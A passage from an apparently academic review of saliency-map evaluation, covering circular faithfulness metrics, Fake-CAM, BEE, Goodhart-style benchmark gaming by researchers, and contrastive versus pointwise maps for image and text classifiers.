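| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) | Labels changed by removing the top word (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
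|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search scores highest, as expected, because it directly maximises the score. It took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. A version that kept only one partial order at each step took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.697. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts this score as a measure of quality would use another method.

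In the table, occlusion has a perfect rank correlation but scores below LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Its perfect score on one metric did not carry over to the other, even though both delete words from the same sentences and use the same model's output.

Another metric, which restores words from least to most important and checks that the model's output rises steadily, also turned out to be broken. The random map came first, at 0.599, and LIME came last, at 0.342. Zhou and Shah attribute this to words that count against the prediction. A good map ranks these words lowest, so the test restores them first and the output dips before it rises. The output rises more steadily when the order is random. Without the random control, someone might have mistaken the ranking for a finding about the methods.

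### A metric for every method

Zhou and Shah also run the argument backwards. Since every metric defines a method, namely the search for its best map, every method can define a metric. Let $d(x)$ be the map that some method produces. The metric scores any other map by how close it comes:

$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert$$

The highest possible score is zero, and the method that supplied $d(x)$ always gets it. This is called the duality of definition and evaluation. It holds for any method, so if $d(x)$ were random noise from a fixed seed, that noise would score highest.

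Researchers use respected explainers as references for scoring saliency maps. VXAI, a catalogue of evaluation methods kept by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), documents this practice. Many studies score maps by their similarity to SHAP's. For images, the reference is sometimes occlusion, as in Selvaraju and colleagues' test of Grad-CAM. Other studies have no fixed reference and treat agreement among several methods as a sign that all of them are reliable. The catalogue also cites a 2020 warning by Kumar and colleagues that validating one explainer against another may pass on biases or assumptions that both share, so it gives little evidence that either is correct.

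The linear models in the previous section show how agreement between methods can mislead. When features are removed by setting them to zero, gradient times input and three other methods all give the same ranking, so a majority vote would favor that ranking over the plain gradient's by four to one. But those four methods all use the same definition of importance, and the plain gradient correctly measures something different.

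An explainer is a sound reference when the claim is only about how closely another method matches it. For example, comparing a fast algorithm's output with exact Shapley values tests how well the algorithm approximates them. The comparison becomes circular when the researcher uses it to claim that the algorithm is faithful to the model, because that conclusion depends on whether Shapley values are themselves faithful.

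### When method and metric alter the input in the same way

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that removal tests implicitly use a reference explainer. A common test removes the top-ranked share of the words and averages the fall in probability. When that share is a single word and the test deletes it, the test becomes occlusion, which they call leave-one-out. They conclude that the test measures how much one attribution method resembles another.

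To show that this matters, Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a BERT language model that classifies film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that BERT considers likely there and averages the effect. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by replacing everything else with a padding symbol. Marg and HEDGE each came with their own removal test. Marg's test replaced words with BERT's suggestions and measured the area under the probability curve, while HEDGE's deleted words and measured the average fall in probability. Ju and colleagues tried each measure with both replacement and deletion.

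| Method | Deletion, average fall (higher is better) | Deletion, area (lower is better) | Replacement, average fall (higher is better) | Replacement, area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 |

Leave-one-out wins whenever the test deletes words, and Marg wins whenever the test replaces them, whichever formula is used. HEDGE lost all four comparisons, so Ju and colleagues designed a test for it that covers the *unimportant* words with padding. HEDGE then came first with 0.978, ahead of leave-one-out at 0.935 and Marg at 0.928. This last test both alters the bottom of the ranking and uses a new symbol, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Marg's lead of 0.391 to 0.378 is also narrow, and the experiment covers only one model and one dataset. But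 the pattern is what we would expect if the argument is right, and it agrees with how replacement values affect rankings on images.

Ju and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should use removal tests to compare methods seems too strong, because a model's output for a shortened sentence is a fact about that model, even if some explainers also rely on it. An explainer that shares an operation with the metric is also not guaranteed to win. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, occlusion and the comprehensiveness metric both delete words, but LIME still beat occlusion by a wide margin. LIME deletes words in many combinations, and the metric deletes them in groups, so LIME resembles the metric more closely. However, a removal test cannot show that its way of altering the input is the right one.

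M4, a benchmark from 2023, ranks saliency methods for image and text models. According to Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, its creators acknowledged that LIME works much like the benchmark's ordered removal tests, which may skew the results. The presentation slides, *M4 NeurIPS2023* (2023), list LIME among the methods and removal of the most relevant parts first among the metrics. Acknowledging the similarity helps careful readers but does not change the rankings.

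### Beliefs that method and metric share

Shared operations are fairly easy to spot by comparing two procedures line by line, but a shared assumption is harder to see because it may look like common sense.

Zhou and Shah give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." It is still praise if any two of the adjectives are removed. Suppose removing any one adjective lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.01, while removing "movie" lowers it by 0.03 because the sentence becomes clumsy. Occlusion ranks "movie" above all three adjectives, and this map gets a perfect score on deletion rank correlation. A map that marked the adjectives would score worse. The method and the metric are both based on the assumption that a word matters only if removing it alone changes the output, which is false when evidence is redundant. Comprehensiveness handles this case better because it also removes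 several words together.

Another such belief is that explanations should be stable, meaning that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Some metrics therefore alter an input slightly and lower a method's score if its map changes. SmoothGrad builds in the same assumption by averaging maps over noisy copies of the input, so one would expect it to score well on these metrics for any model.

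Ju and colleagues tested the assumption that a model gives similar texts the same label for the same reasons. To make the model's reasons visible, they trained it in two parts. An extractor selects about 20% of the words, and a classifier receives only those. They then searched for synonyms that would keep the label the same but change the selection as much as possible. For 31.8% of the film reviews, they could replace 10% of the words and get a selection that had no overlap with the original one. When they replaced 20%, this rose to 50.5%. A faithful map should change in these cases, but a stability metric would penalise it for changing. Ordinary rewording probably affects the model less, because they searched for the worst cases. Still, the same label on a similar text is weak evidence of the same reasons, especially when there are only two labels.

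The remaining trap Ju and colleagues describe is using human annotations as a reference, which works only if the model reasons as people do. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% right. When they replaced the questions with blanks, it still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time. Most people would consider the question essential evidence, but for many of these examples, a saliency map that marked it as essential would be plausible yet wrong about how the model reached its answer.

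### Choosing the map by its score

The most direct route to circularity is to let the metric pick the map. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *BEE*, do this for image classifiers. BEE extends integrated gradients, which needs a reference input to start from. Researchers have never agreed on the best one, so BEE draws it at random from five types: a constant, a blurred copy, uniform noise, noise centred on the original, or material from training images. It applies this to activations inside the network instead of pixels. In a training phase it learns, separately for each metric, which type tends to give high scores. Then, for each test image, it draws eight references, computes the eight maps $M$ and keeps the one that the metric *s* scores highest:

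$$m_{\text{BEE}} = \arg\max_{m \in M} s(m)$$

On a ResNet101 network, BEE led on all eight metrics. Its deletion score was 11.19, compared with 13.18 for the best competing method (lower is better), and its insertion score was 51.15, compared with 48.14 (higher is better). A version that keeps learning on the test image did even better. Barkan and colleagues take these results as evidence that BEE explains vision models well.

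The results are weaker evidence for BEE than they appear, because BEE computed eight maps for each image and checked their scores before submitting one, while the rival methods submitted a single map each. BEE's learning does add something beyond repeated attempts, since drawing the five reference types equally often and keeping the best map did clearly worse. But BEE learns which references score well on the same metric that is used to judge it. A better trial would choose the map with one metric and judge it with another that alters the image differently.

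The choice of reference also depended heavily on the metric. For insertion, noise centred on the original produced the winning map in 41% of cases and uniform noise in 26%. For deletion, the figures were 19% and 51%. BEE can therefore return different maps of the same photograph for insertion and deletion, each the best available by that metric, although the network processed the photograph only once. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that, with no agreed metric, it makes sense to adapt the map to whichever one the user cares about. That is a reasonable case for BEE as a tool, but a user who wants to know what the network relied on has no metric in mind, and BEE gives no way to choose between the maps.

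### High scores for useless maps

Optimising a metric does little harm if only good maps can score well, but an almost blank map gets a near-perfect score on one popular pair of metrics.

The pair comes from work on class activation mapping (CAM), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. Both metrics multiply the image by the map, so that bright areas survive and dark areas fade, and run the network on the result. If $y_c$ is the class score for the full image and $o_c$ the score for the masked one, then for a single image:

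$$\text{Average Drop} = 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, y_c - o_c)}{y_c}$$

Low values are good. Average Increase is the percentage of images that score higher when masked, and high values are good.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built Fake-CAM to exploit this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Its map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0, so applying it to the image removes only that pixel and the class score hardly changes. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.38%, compared with 8.61% for Score-CAM, the best real method, and 32.99% for Grad-CAM. Its Average Increase was 47.54%, also better than Score-CAM's 46.00%. One might expect a figure just under half if deleting a corner pixel raises or lowers the score more or less at random.

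Poppi and colleagues say that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both metrics for all six networks. Their figures support this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM had a better Average Increase on two networks, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM did poorly on deletion, where lower scores are better, and insertion, where higher scores are better. On ResNet-50, its deletion score was 38.06 against Score-CAM's 13.33, and its insertion score was 38.72 against 54.16.

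Score-CAM had the lowest Average Drop of the real methods on every network, perhaps partly because the method and the metric share an operation. Score-CAM weights a feature map by multiplying the image by it and measuring how much the class score rises. Average Drop multiplies the image by the finished saliency map and measures how much the class score falls. Score-CAM also did well on insertion and deletion, so this similarity is probably not the whole explanation, though those tests too mask the image and measure the class score.

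As a remedy, Poppi and colleagues combine Average Drop with two other measures, complexity and coherency, in a harmonic mean, which is low if any part is low. Complexity penalises maps that highlight much of the image. Coherency measures whether the method returns the same map when given the masked image. Fake-CAM has the worst possible complexity, so its combined score is 0.01 out of 100, while the real methods mostly score between 70 and 82.

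This stops Fake-CAM, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that one can construct naive maps that do well on both complexity and Average Drop. Such maps might also score well on coherency. A method that put the same small spot in the middle of every image would have perfect coherency and low complexity, and its Average Drop might be tolerable because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Average Drop and Average Increase remain in wide use, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026). Both are among the eight metrics on which BEE came first.

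### Raising the score without touching the map

Researchers can also alter the model while leaving the maps unchanged. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) does this for the metrics comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.

Neither the selected words alone nor the text without them looks like a normal text, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell such fragments from complete texts and wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper passes complete texts to the classifier as usual. If the detector identifies the input as the words selected for some label, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for that label, and if it identifies the input as the remaining text, the wrapper returns 0.

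On a set of film reviews, the wrapper did not change the classifier's accuracy on complete texts, but it raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations taken from the model's attention weights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. Hsia and colleagues also combine the two metrics by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, so that higher is better. On this score, random words got 0.77 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best of the real methods without it, got 0.37.

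They describe the explanations as unchanged. This is clearest for attention weights and random words, because neither method shows the model an incomplete text. LIME does, so the wrapper might have altered some of its maps.

A line of algebra explains why the trick works. Let *c* be the probability the model gives its predicted class on the complete text, *r* the selected words and $x \setminus r$ the remainder. The combined score is:

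$$\big(c - f(x \setminus r)\big) + \big(f(r) - c\big) = f(r) - f(x \setminus r)$$

The *c* cancels, so the complete text only determines which class is scored, and the score depends entirely on the model's outputs for two fragments. Two models that agree on every complete text can therefore get very different scores for the same map. The same cancellation happens in the score that Zhou and Shah's beam search maximises.

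Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a metric designed to resist a different kind of cheating, in which a method marks a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one so that a classifier can read the label off the punctuation. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the right label from the marked words alone. The evaluator should fail on an arbitrary code, since a comma gives no information about the film. Hsia and colleagues instead marked words that are more common in training reviews with the predicted label than in the others. With 10 words the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%. These maps change with the class and would look sensible to most readers, but they depend on the classifier only through its predicted label,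 so they cannot show how it reached that prediction.

### When is it fair to optimise a metric?

Zhou and Shah think that worries about Goodhart's law are mostly misplaced. They argue that if a metric measures quality, the map that maximises it is the best map, and a method that scores well without aiming to is just a less direct way to find such a map. Hsia and colleagues agree that benchmarks exist to be optimised, and say that efforts to reduce error on ImageNet led to real advances in computer vision. But they argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are not good enough metrics to be used as benchmarks in this way.

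These two papers study the same pair of metrics and reach opposite conclusions, but their results are compatible. Zhou and Shah look for better maps for a fixed model, while Hsia and colleagues change the model and keep the maps fixed. A wrapper around the model is therefore not a concern for someone comparing methods on a model that a third party trained, but it is more of a concern for a regulator who receives both the model and its explanations from the same company.

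Zhou and Shah defend beam search by showing that it does well on tests it did not optimise. It needed to remove the fewest words to change the label, and was close behind the leaders when only the top word was removed. They also added noise to the word ranks to check whether its maps depended on quirks of particular sentences with words deleted. Its scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed ahead even after many words had swapped ranks. This is good evidence that the search did not exploit the exact formula it optimised. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because all these tests delete words and measure the same model's output, so they will all be misleading if deletion is the wrong way to find out what the model used.

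Tests that do not rely on deletion gave a more mixed result. Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of their sentences, then inserted or substituted words that gave the new label away, so that a model had to rely on those words to be accurate. When the clue was a single inserted word, beam search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. Of four harder settings, beam search came first in one, where only the positive examples received an inserted sentence. On average it ranked 92% of the inserted words at the top, against 84% for LIME. Zhou and Shah explain that this setting matches how their metric works, since deleting the inserted words removes the only evidence for the label. In the other three, LIME or SHAP found more of the planted words. When both classes received an inserted sentence, even the plain gradient did slightly better than beam search (70% against 67%), although it had been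 the worst real method on the score that beam search maximises.

So the reply works when the metric measures exactly what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know which five words to delete so that a filter stops flagging a text should search for those words directly, and has no reason to use LIME. The score defines this task, so nobody needs to justify it as a proxy for something else.

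A high score on the metric a map was optimised for does not show what the model used on the intact input. Fake-CAM shows that the best-scoring map may contain no explanation, and BEE shows that different metrics can select different maps for the same prediction. Zhou and Shah come close to making this point. They note that their planted words avoid the circularity because the saliency method has no access to the answer, and they recommend judging explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to practical work, such as finding a spurious correlation before a model is deployed.

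## Which question does the map answer, and does the score ask the same one?

A method can also score well or badly because the metric measures a different output from the one its map explains. Removing part of an image can affect the class's logit, its probability and the predicted label differently, so a map that is right about one of them may score badly on a metric that measures another.

### Two correct maps of one image

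Suppose a classifier has two classes, *u* and *v*, and an image has two regions, *L* and *R*. Each region counts as 1 when it is visible and 0 when it is removed, and the logits are:

$$s_u = 4L + R, \qquad s_v = 4L$$

*L* might be a dog's furry body, which supports breeds *u* and *v* equally, and *R* its pale eyes, which support only *u*. A pointwise map for *u* marks *L*, which supplies 4 of the 5 points in *u*'s logit. A contrastive map for *u* against *v* marks *R*, because $s_u - s_v = R$.

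| Removed | Logit of *u* | Logit of *v* | Probability of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| *L* | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| *R* | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both maps are correct, and which one scores better depends on the output the test tracks. The pointwise map scores better in a deletion test that tracks the logit, because removing *L* cuts the logit from 5 to 1, while removing *R* cuts it only to 4. If the test tracks the probability instead, removing *L* changes nothing and removing *R* lowers the probability to 0.50, so the contrastive map scores better. Insertion gives the same two results. The replacement value does not cause this difference, because zero removes each region completely.

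### A map of the probability is already contrastive

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, show that this conflict runs through the whole family of gradient methods. The softmax ties every probability to every logit, so the gradient of a probability contains the gradients of all the logits. For target class *t*:

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_i} = P_t(1-P_t)\left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{S_k}}$$

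The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it does not affect the ranking. The rest is the map for *t* minus a weighted average of the maps for the other classes, with more weight on classes the model gives a higher probability. For the classifier with logits of 4 for husky, 3 for shih-tzu and 0 for tabby cat, the weights are 0.95 for shih-tzu and 0.05 for tabby cat. Someone who asks for a gradient map of the probability of "husky" is therefore asking almost entirely why the model scored husky higher than shih-tzu.

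The same holds for gradient times input, and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. The conflict disappears when a model has a single output for a yes-or-no question, because that logit already serves as the difference between two logits.

Contrastive maps predate this result. Gu, Yang and Tresp built them for layer-wise relevance propagation in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), after finding that the standard method produced the same map for a zebra and an elephant in one photograph. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to questions of the form "why P, rather than Q?" in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020).

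Calling a map "contrastive" doesn't specify what the class is compared with. One option is to subtract the plain average of the maps for all other classes, but Wang and Wang found that this hardly changed the original map on a dataset of 200 bird species, because the other classes largely cancelled out. Another is to subtract only the runner-up's map, but then the maps for the top two classes are exact negatives, and a strong third class has no influence. In one of their photographs, the bird's head supported both the most probable species and the third. Subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' maps showed that the head supported the third species more, which subtracting only the runner-up's map missed.

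Wang and Wang also argue that a map of one logit explains a classification poorly. Raising a feature's weight by the same amount for every class raises all the logits equally and changes no probability, but it makes the feature more important in every logit map. In the two-region example, replacing 4 with 40 in both formulas would make *L* ten times as bright without changing the classifier's behaviour.

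*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, used this trick for another purpose. It raised the weight of the top-left pixel equally for all ten classes in a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the brightest pixel of every map moved to the corner, so the share of maps whose brightest pixel fell on the digit dropped from 100% to 0%. The paper presented the corner maps as faithful maps that a plausibility metric had wrongly given low scores. They are faithful to the logit but not to the probability, which the corner pixel does not affect.

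In practice, people mix up the probability and the logit without noticing. According to Wang and Wang, most methods that alter the input explain the probability, as does integrated gradients as originally proposed, while other methods that pass a signal back through the network usually explain the logit. Classifiers in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually stop before the softmax, so a method meant for the probability ends up explaining the logit. Wang and Wang report this problem in the explanation toolkits Captum and TorchRay. RISE averages probabilities and Grad-CAM differentiates a logit, so a benchmark that ranks them by the fall in probability has a further bias towards RISE.

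### What happens when each map meets each output

Wang and Wang measured the difference by changing every pixel very slightly in the direction given by a map and recording the change in the logit, the probability and the accuracy. They tested nine convolutional networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Weighted contrastive maps raised the probability and the accuracy more than the alternatives did, and changes in the logit did not match changes in either.

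Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment. They had to correct an equation, and learned from the original authors that the limit on each pixel's change had been three times the published figure. They found the same pattern. Weighted contrastive maps and contrastive maps against the runner-up raised the probability and the accuracy, while ordinary maps and those that subtract the plain average raised the logit.

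Most of this result follows from calculus. If no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount, the step that raises a quantity fastest follows the sign of that quantity's gradient. The weighted contrastive map is the gradient of the probability, up to a constant, and the ordinary map is the gradient of the logit, so each map scores better on the output it was differentiated from. The experiment confirms that, in real networks, the best step for raising one output is not the best for raising the other, but it gives no reason to prefer either map.

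A masking experiment is a stronger test because it changes large areas of the image, so the gradient no longer guarantees the result. Wang and Wang kept the parts of a bird photograph that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive and blurred the rest. They used photographs in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1, and measured how the top two species split their combined probability. The second species' share averaged 0.29 on the intact photographs. It rose to 0.41 when they kept the positive area of that species' ordinary map, and to 0.78 when they used its contrastive map instead. Eriksson and colleagues got 0.46 and 0.76 when they changed the same number of pixels for both maps.

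So the contrastive maps do find regions that can change the decision. But the share depends only on the gap between the two logits, which contrastive maps are meant to explain. An ordinary map of the second species is not meant to show how that species differs from the first. In Wang and Wang's experiments, maps of the logit were better at locating the object, while maps of the probability were better at showing the contrast between classes. They suggest choosing between them according to the purpose.

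The approach does not carry over to every method. When Eriksson and colleagues adapted FullGrad, its maps were entirely negative and showed no contrast until the team rescaled them.

### Why accuracy is the wrong output for a map of one class

Some removal tests measure how often the model's label is correct. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* calls this the indicator flaw. A map of one class shows what affects that class's score, but the label depends on which class scores highest, and the map has no information about the other classes. The flaw appears even in a linear model, where the correct map of a logit is known.

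The paper's counterexample has two features, both equal to 1, and three classes. Class 1 gives the features weights of 2 and 1. Class 2 gives them $\sqrt{6}$ and 0, and class 3 gives them $\sqrt{5}$ and 0. The true class is class 1, and its map assigns 2 to the first feature and 1 to the second. The last column below, which is not in the paper, adds the probability:

| Feature masked | Logits of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted class | Probability of class 1 |
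|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2.45, 2.24 | 1 | 0.49 |
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Second | 2, 2.45, 2.24 | 2 | 0.26 |

Masking the feature that matters more to class 1 doesn't change the label, because that feature matters even more to the other two classes and masking it lowers their scores more. Masking the less important feature does change the label. A test based on accuracy would therefore rate a map higher if it put the two features in the wrong order.

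The paper recommends tracking the predicted score instead, and defines the model's output as its value before the final activation, the logit. The probability has the same flaw as accuracy, since masking the most important feature *raises* the probability of class 1 from 0.49 to 0.58. Someone who took "predicted score" to mean the softmax score, which most deletion tests use, would still reject the correct map of the logit.

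Accuracy is a more reasonable output for contrastive maps, since both depend on the gaps between classes. Wang and Wang could therefore use it as evidence for their weighted maps without contradicting their earlier objection. Accuracy is still a coarse measure, because a map that narrows a gap scores no better unless the label changes.

The objection also applies to ROAR, because retraining the network does not remove the mismatch between a map for one class and an accuracy score that depends on all classes.

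### Comparing maps that know the class with maps that do not

Attention rollout produces the same map whichever class the user chooses, so it is at a disadvantage in a test that tracks the score of one class. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried to measure how much this disadvantage matters in a medical setting.

They used 1,022 magnetic resonance scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and set aside 116 of them for testing. Their classifier is a transformer that treats a three-dimensional scan as a sequence of slices, extracts features from each slice and then combines the slices. They compared seven methods. Attention rollout and last-layer attention, which shows only the final layer's attention weights, are class-agnostic. The other five use the gradient of a class score:

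- Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers
- HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first
- Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by gradients
- gradient attention rollout, which adds gradients to ordinary rollout
- GMAR, which uses the size of the gradients to weight the transformer's parallel attention maps before rollout

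A transformer processes an image as separate patches, so one can block a patch inside the attention calculation and have the model compute its output without that patch. This removes the need to choose a replacement value. Poolpol and colleagues compared this attention masking with painting patches black, painting them white and filling them with the scan's lowest intensity.

With black patches, random removal had a deletion score of 0.355 (lower is better), and every real method scored between 0.346 and 0.358. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. These scores are all close to one third, the average for a model guessing among three classes, so black patches probably disrupted the model whatever their order. With attention masking, the random score rose to 0.512 and the methods separated clearly, so Poolpol and colleagues used it for their main comparison.

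To compare the two kinds of method fairly, they made a class-agnostic version of each gradient method by averaging its maps over the three classes.

| Method | Deletion, class-specific (lower is better) | Deletion, class-agnostic (lower is better) | Insertion, class-specific (higher is better) | Insertion, class-agnostic (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
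| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |

Class-specific Grad-CAM scores 0.336 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.413 for attention rollout. After averaging, its score rises to 0.475, which is worse than rollout's and closer to that of random removal than to its own earlier score. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having information about the class, not from better tracing of what the model used.

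The strongest support for this is a comparison that they do not single out. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout, which improves the deletion score from 0.413 to 0.336. Averaging over classes brings the score back to 0.409, so almost all of the gain disappears when the class information is removed, even though the gradients remain. The two methods are not perfectly matched, because ordinary rollout works slice by slice and needs a further weighting to combine the slices.

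Averaging made little difference to the other three gradient methods, and Grad-SAM even improved slightly. They accept a target class, but their scores hardly depended on it. For GMAR this may be because it uses only the size of the gradients. (GMAR's class-specific deletion score under attention masking is 0.412 in another of the paper's tables, without explanation, so its place in the ranking is uncertain.)

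Besides averaging, the class-agnostic versions use absolute gradients where the originals use a ReLU, so that evidence for one class does not cancel evidence against another. A patch that counts strongly against "malignant" then becomes bright, and removing it early may raise the probability that the test is meant to lower. Some of Grad-CAM's loss may come from this change, and testing a class-specific Grad-CAM with absolute gradients would have shown how much. Poolpol and colleagues say they do not claim that their way of removing the class is the best.

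The classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of 0.57 on three classes. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns what a model does, however well it performs. That is right in principle, but they acknowledge that the ranking may not hold for stronger models. A model that barely separates benign from malignant lesions may have little class-specific evidence for a map to show. They also trained only one model, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between scans but not between models.

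Whether it is fair to remove class information depends on the purpose of the comparison. A radiologist who asks why the model predicted "malignant" needs a map for that class, so the test should count rollout's inability to provide one as a defect. A researcher who wants to know whether gradients trace information through a transformer better than attention weights do should hold the class information constant. Ranking both kinds of method in a single table suits the radiologist's purpose, but readers may take it as an answer to the researcher's question.

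### Scores built for contrastive questions

If a deletion test of one class cannot judge a contrastive map properly, one remedy is a metric that tracks both classes. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, proposed two. Let *c* be the class to explain and *C′* its rivals. After the test has deleted the brightest $r-1$ pixels, the contrastive score is:

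$$s(r) = P(c)\,\big(1 - P(C')\big)$$

The score should fall quickly if the map marks what favours *c* over its rivals. Contrastive AUC, or CAUC, adds up *s* while the test deletes the salient pixels, meaning those at least half as bright as the brightest one, and divides by the number of pixels in the image. Low values are good. CDROP takes the total fall in *s* once all $n_\delta$ salient pixels are gone and divides it by a penalty for marking many pixels:

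$$\text{CDROP} = \frac{s(1) - s(n_\delta + 1)}{\log_2\!\big(1 + \max(n_\delta, \tau)/\tau\big)}$$

Higher values are better, and $\tau$ is 5% of the image. Xie and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that too many bright pixels distract people. That argument is about viewers, but the metric is supposed to measure faithfulness.

The penalty can decide the result. In one of the paper's examples, a network's five most probable classes were all stringed instruments, led by cello at 0.84. The paper's own contrastive map for "cello" against "violin" had 2,377 salient pixels and a CDROP of 0.505, while the ordinary map had 12,402 and scored 0.309. If the image had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the penalty divided the ordinary map's score by about 2.6 and left the contrastive map's unchanged. Without the penalty, the ordinary map would have won with a score of about 0.79. Precision may well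 be worth rewarding, but a single score doesn't show how much of the contrastive map's lead comes from it.

CAUC has a different weakness, which is that a map's score depends on the other maps in the comparison. Maps differ in how many salient pixels they have, so Xie and colleagues compare them over the smallest number found in any map in the group. With RISE as the underlying explainer, their method had the same CDROP in two comparisons on a ResNet50, but its CAUC was 0.00408 in one and 0.00307 in the other.

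Elisha and colleagues criticise both CAUC and CDROP, along with the Class Deviation Score (CDS), which *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used to test its own contrastive method. They object that CDS measures only what happens to the target class, not to any particular rival. They also object that CAUC's brightness threshold suits maps that are mostly zero, whereas many transformer maps are dense, and that CDROP inherits this problem.

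Their remaining complaint about CAUC is less convincing as they state it. They say that multiplying the probabilities penalises maps when the rival starts with a low probability, because CAUC then comes out misleadingly low. But a low CAUC is a good score, as their own results table indicates. The problem with an improbable rival is that $1 - P(C')$ stays close to 1, so CAUC becomes an ordinary deletion test of *c* and measures hardly any contrast.

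### Two axes and four metrics

Elisha and colleagues propose RFxG ("reference frame × granularity"), a framework that sorts the questions a map can answer along two axes. The reference frame is whether the explanation is pointwise or contrastive. Granularity is how broad the category is, so "why a husky?" and "why a dog?" are both pointwise but may need different maps. Fur might explain "dog" but not help separate a husky from another breed.

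Existing removal tests mostly cover pointwise questions about a single class, so the researchers add four metrics for other combinations. Each metric blackens the top 10 to 90% of the pixels in steps of 10% and takes the area under a curve. Let $x_\alpha$ be the image with a share $\alpha$ of its pixels blackened, $f_c$ the probability of class *c*, *A* the predicted class and *B* the most probable other class in the same group. The groups $G_A$ and $G_B$ come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and each contain at least five classes.

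The Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) is for questions such as "why a sports car and not a convertible?":

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

It tests the map for *B* over *A*. If that map is good, blackening its top pixels should remove what favours *B* and leave *A* ahead.

Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) compares a class with the rest of its group, as in "why a sports car and not another car?". It averages the fall in the class and the mean rise in the others:

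$$\text{CGC} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k \in G_A}\big(f_k(x_\alpha) - f_k(x)\big) + f_A(x) - f_A(x_\alpha)\right)\right]$$

Here $G_A$ leaves out *A* itself. The Pointwise Group Score (PGS), for "why a car?", takes the mean fall over the whole group:

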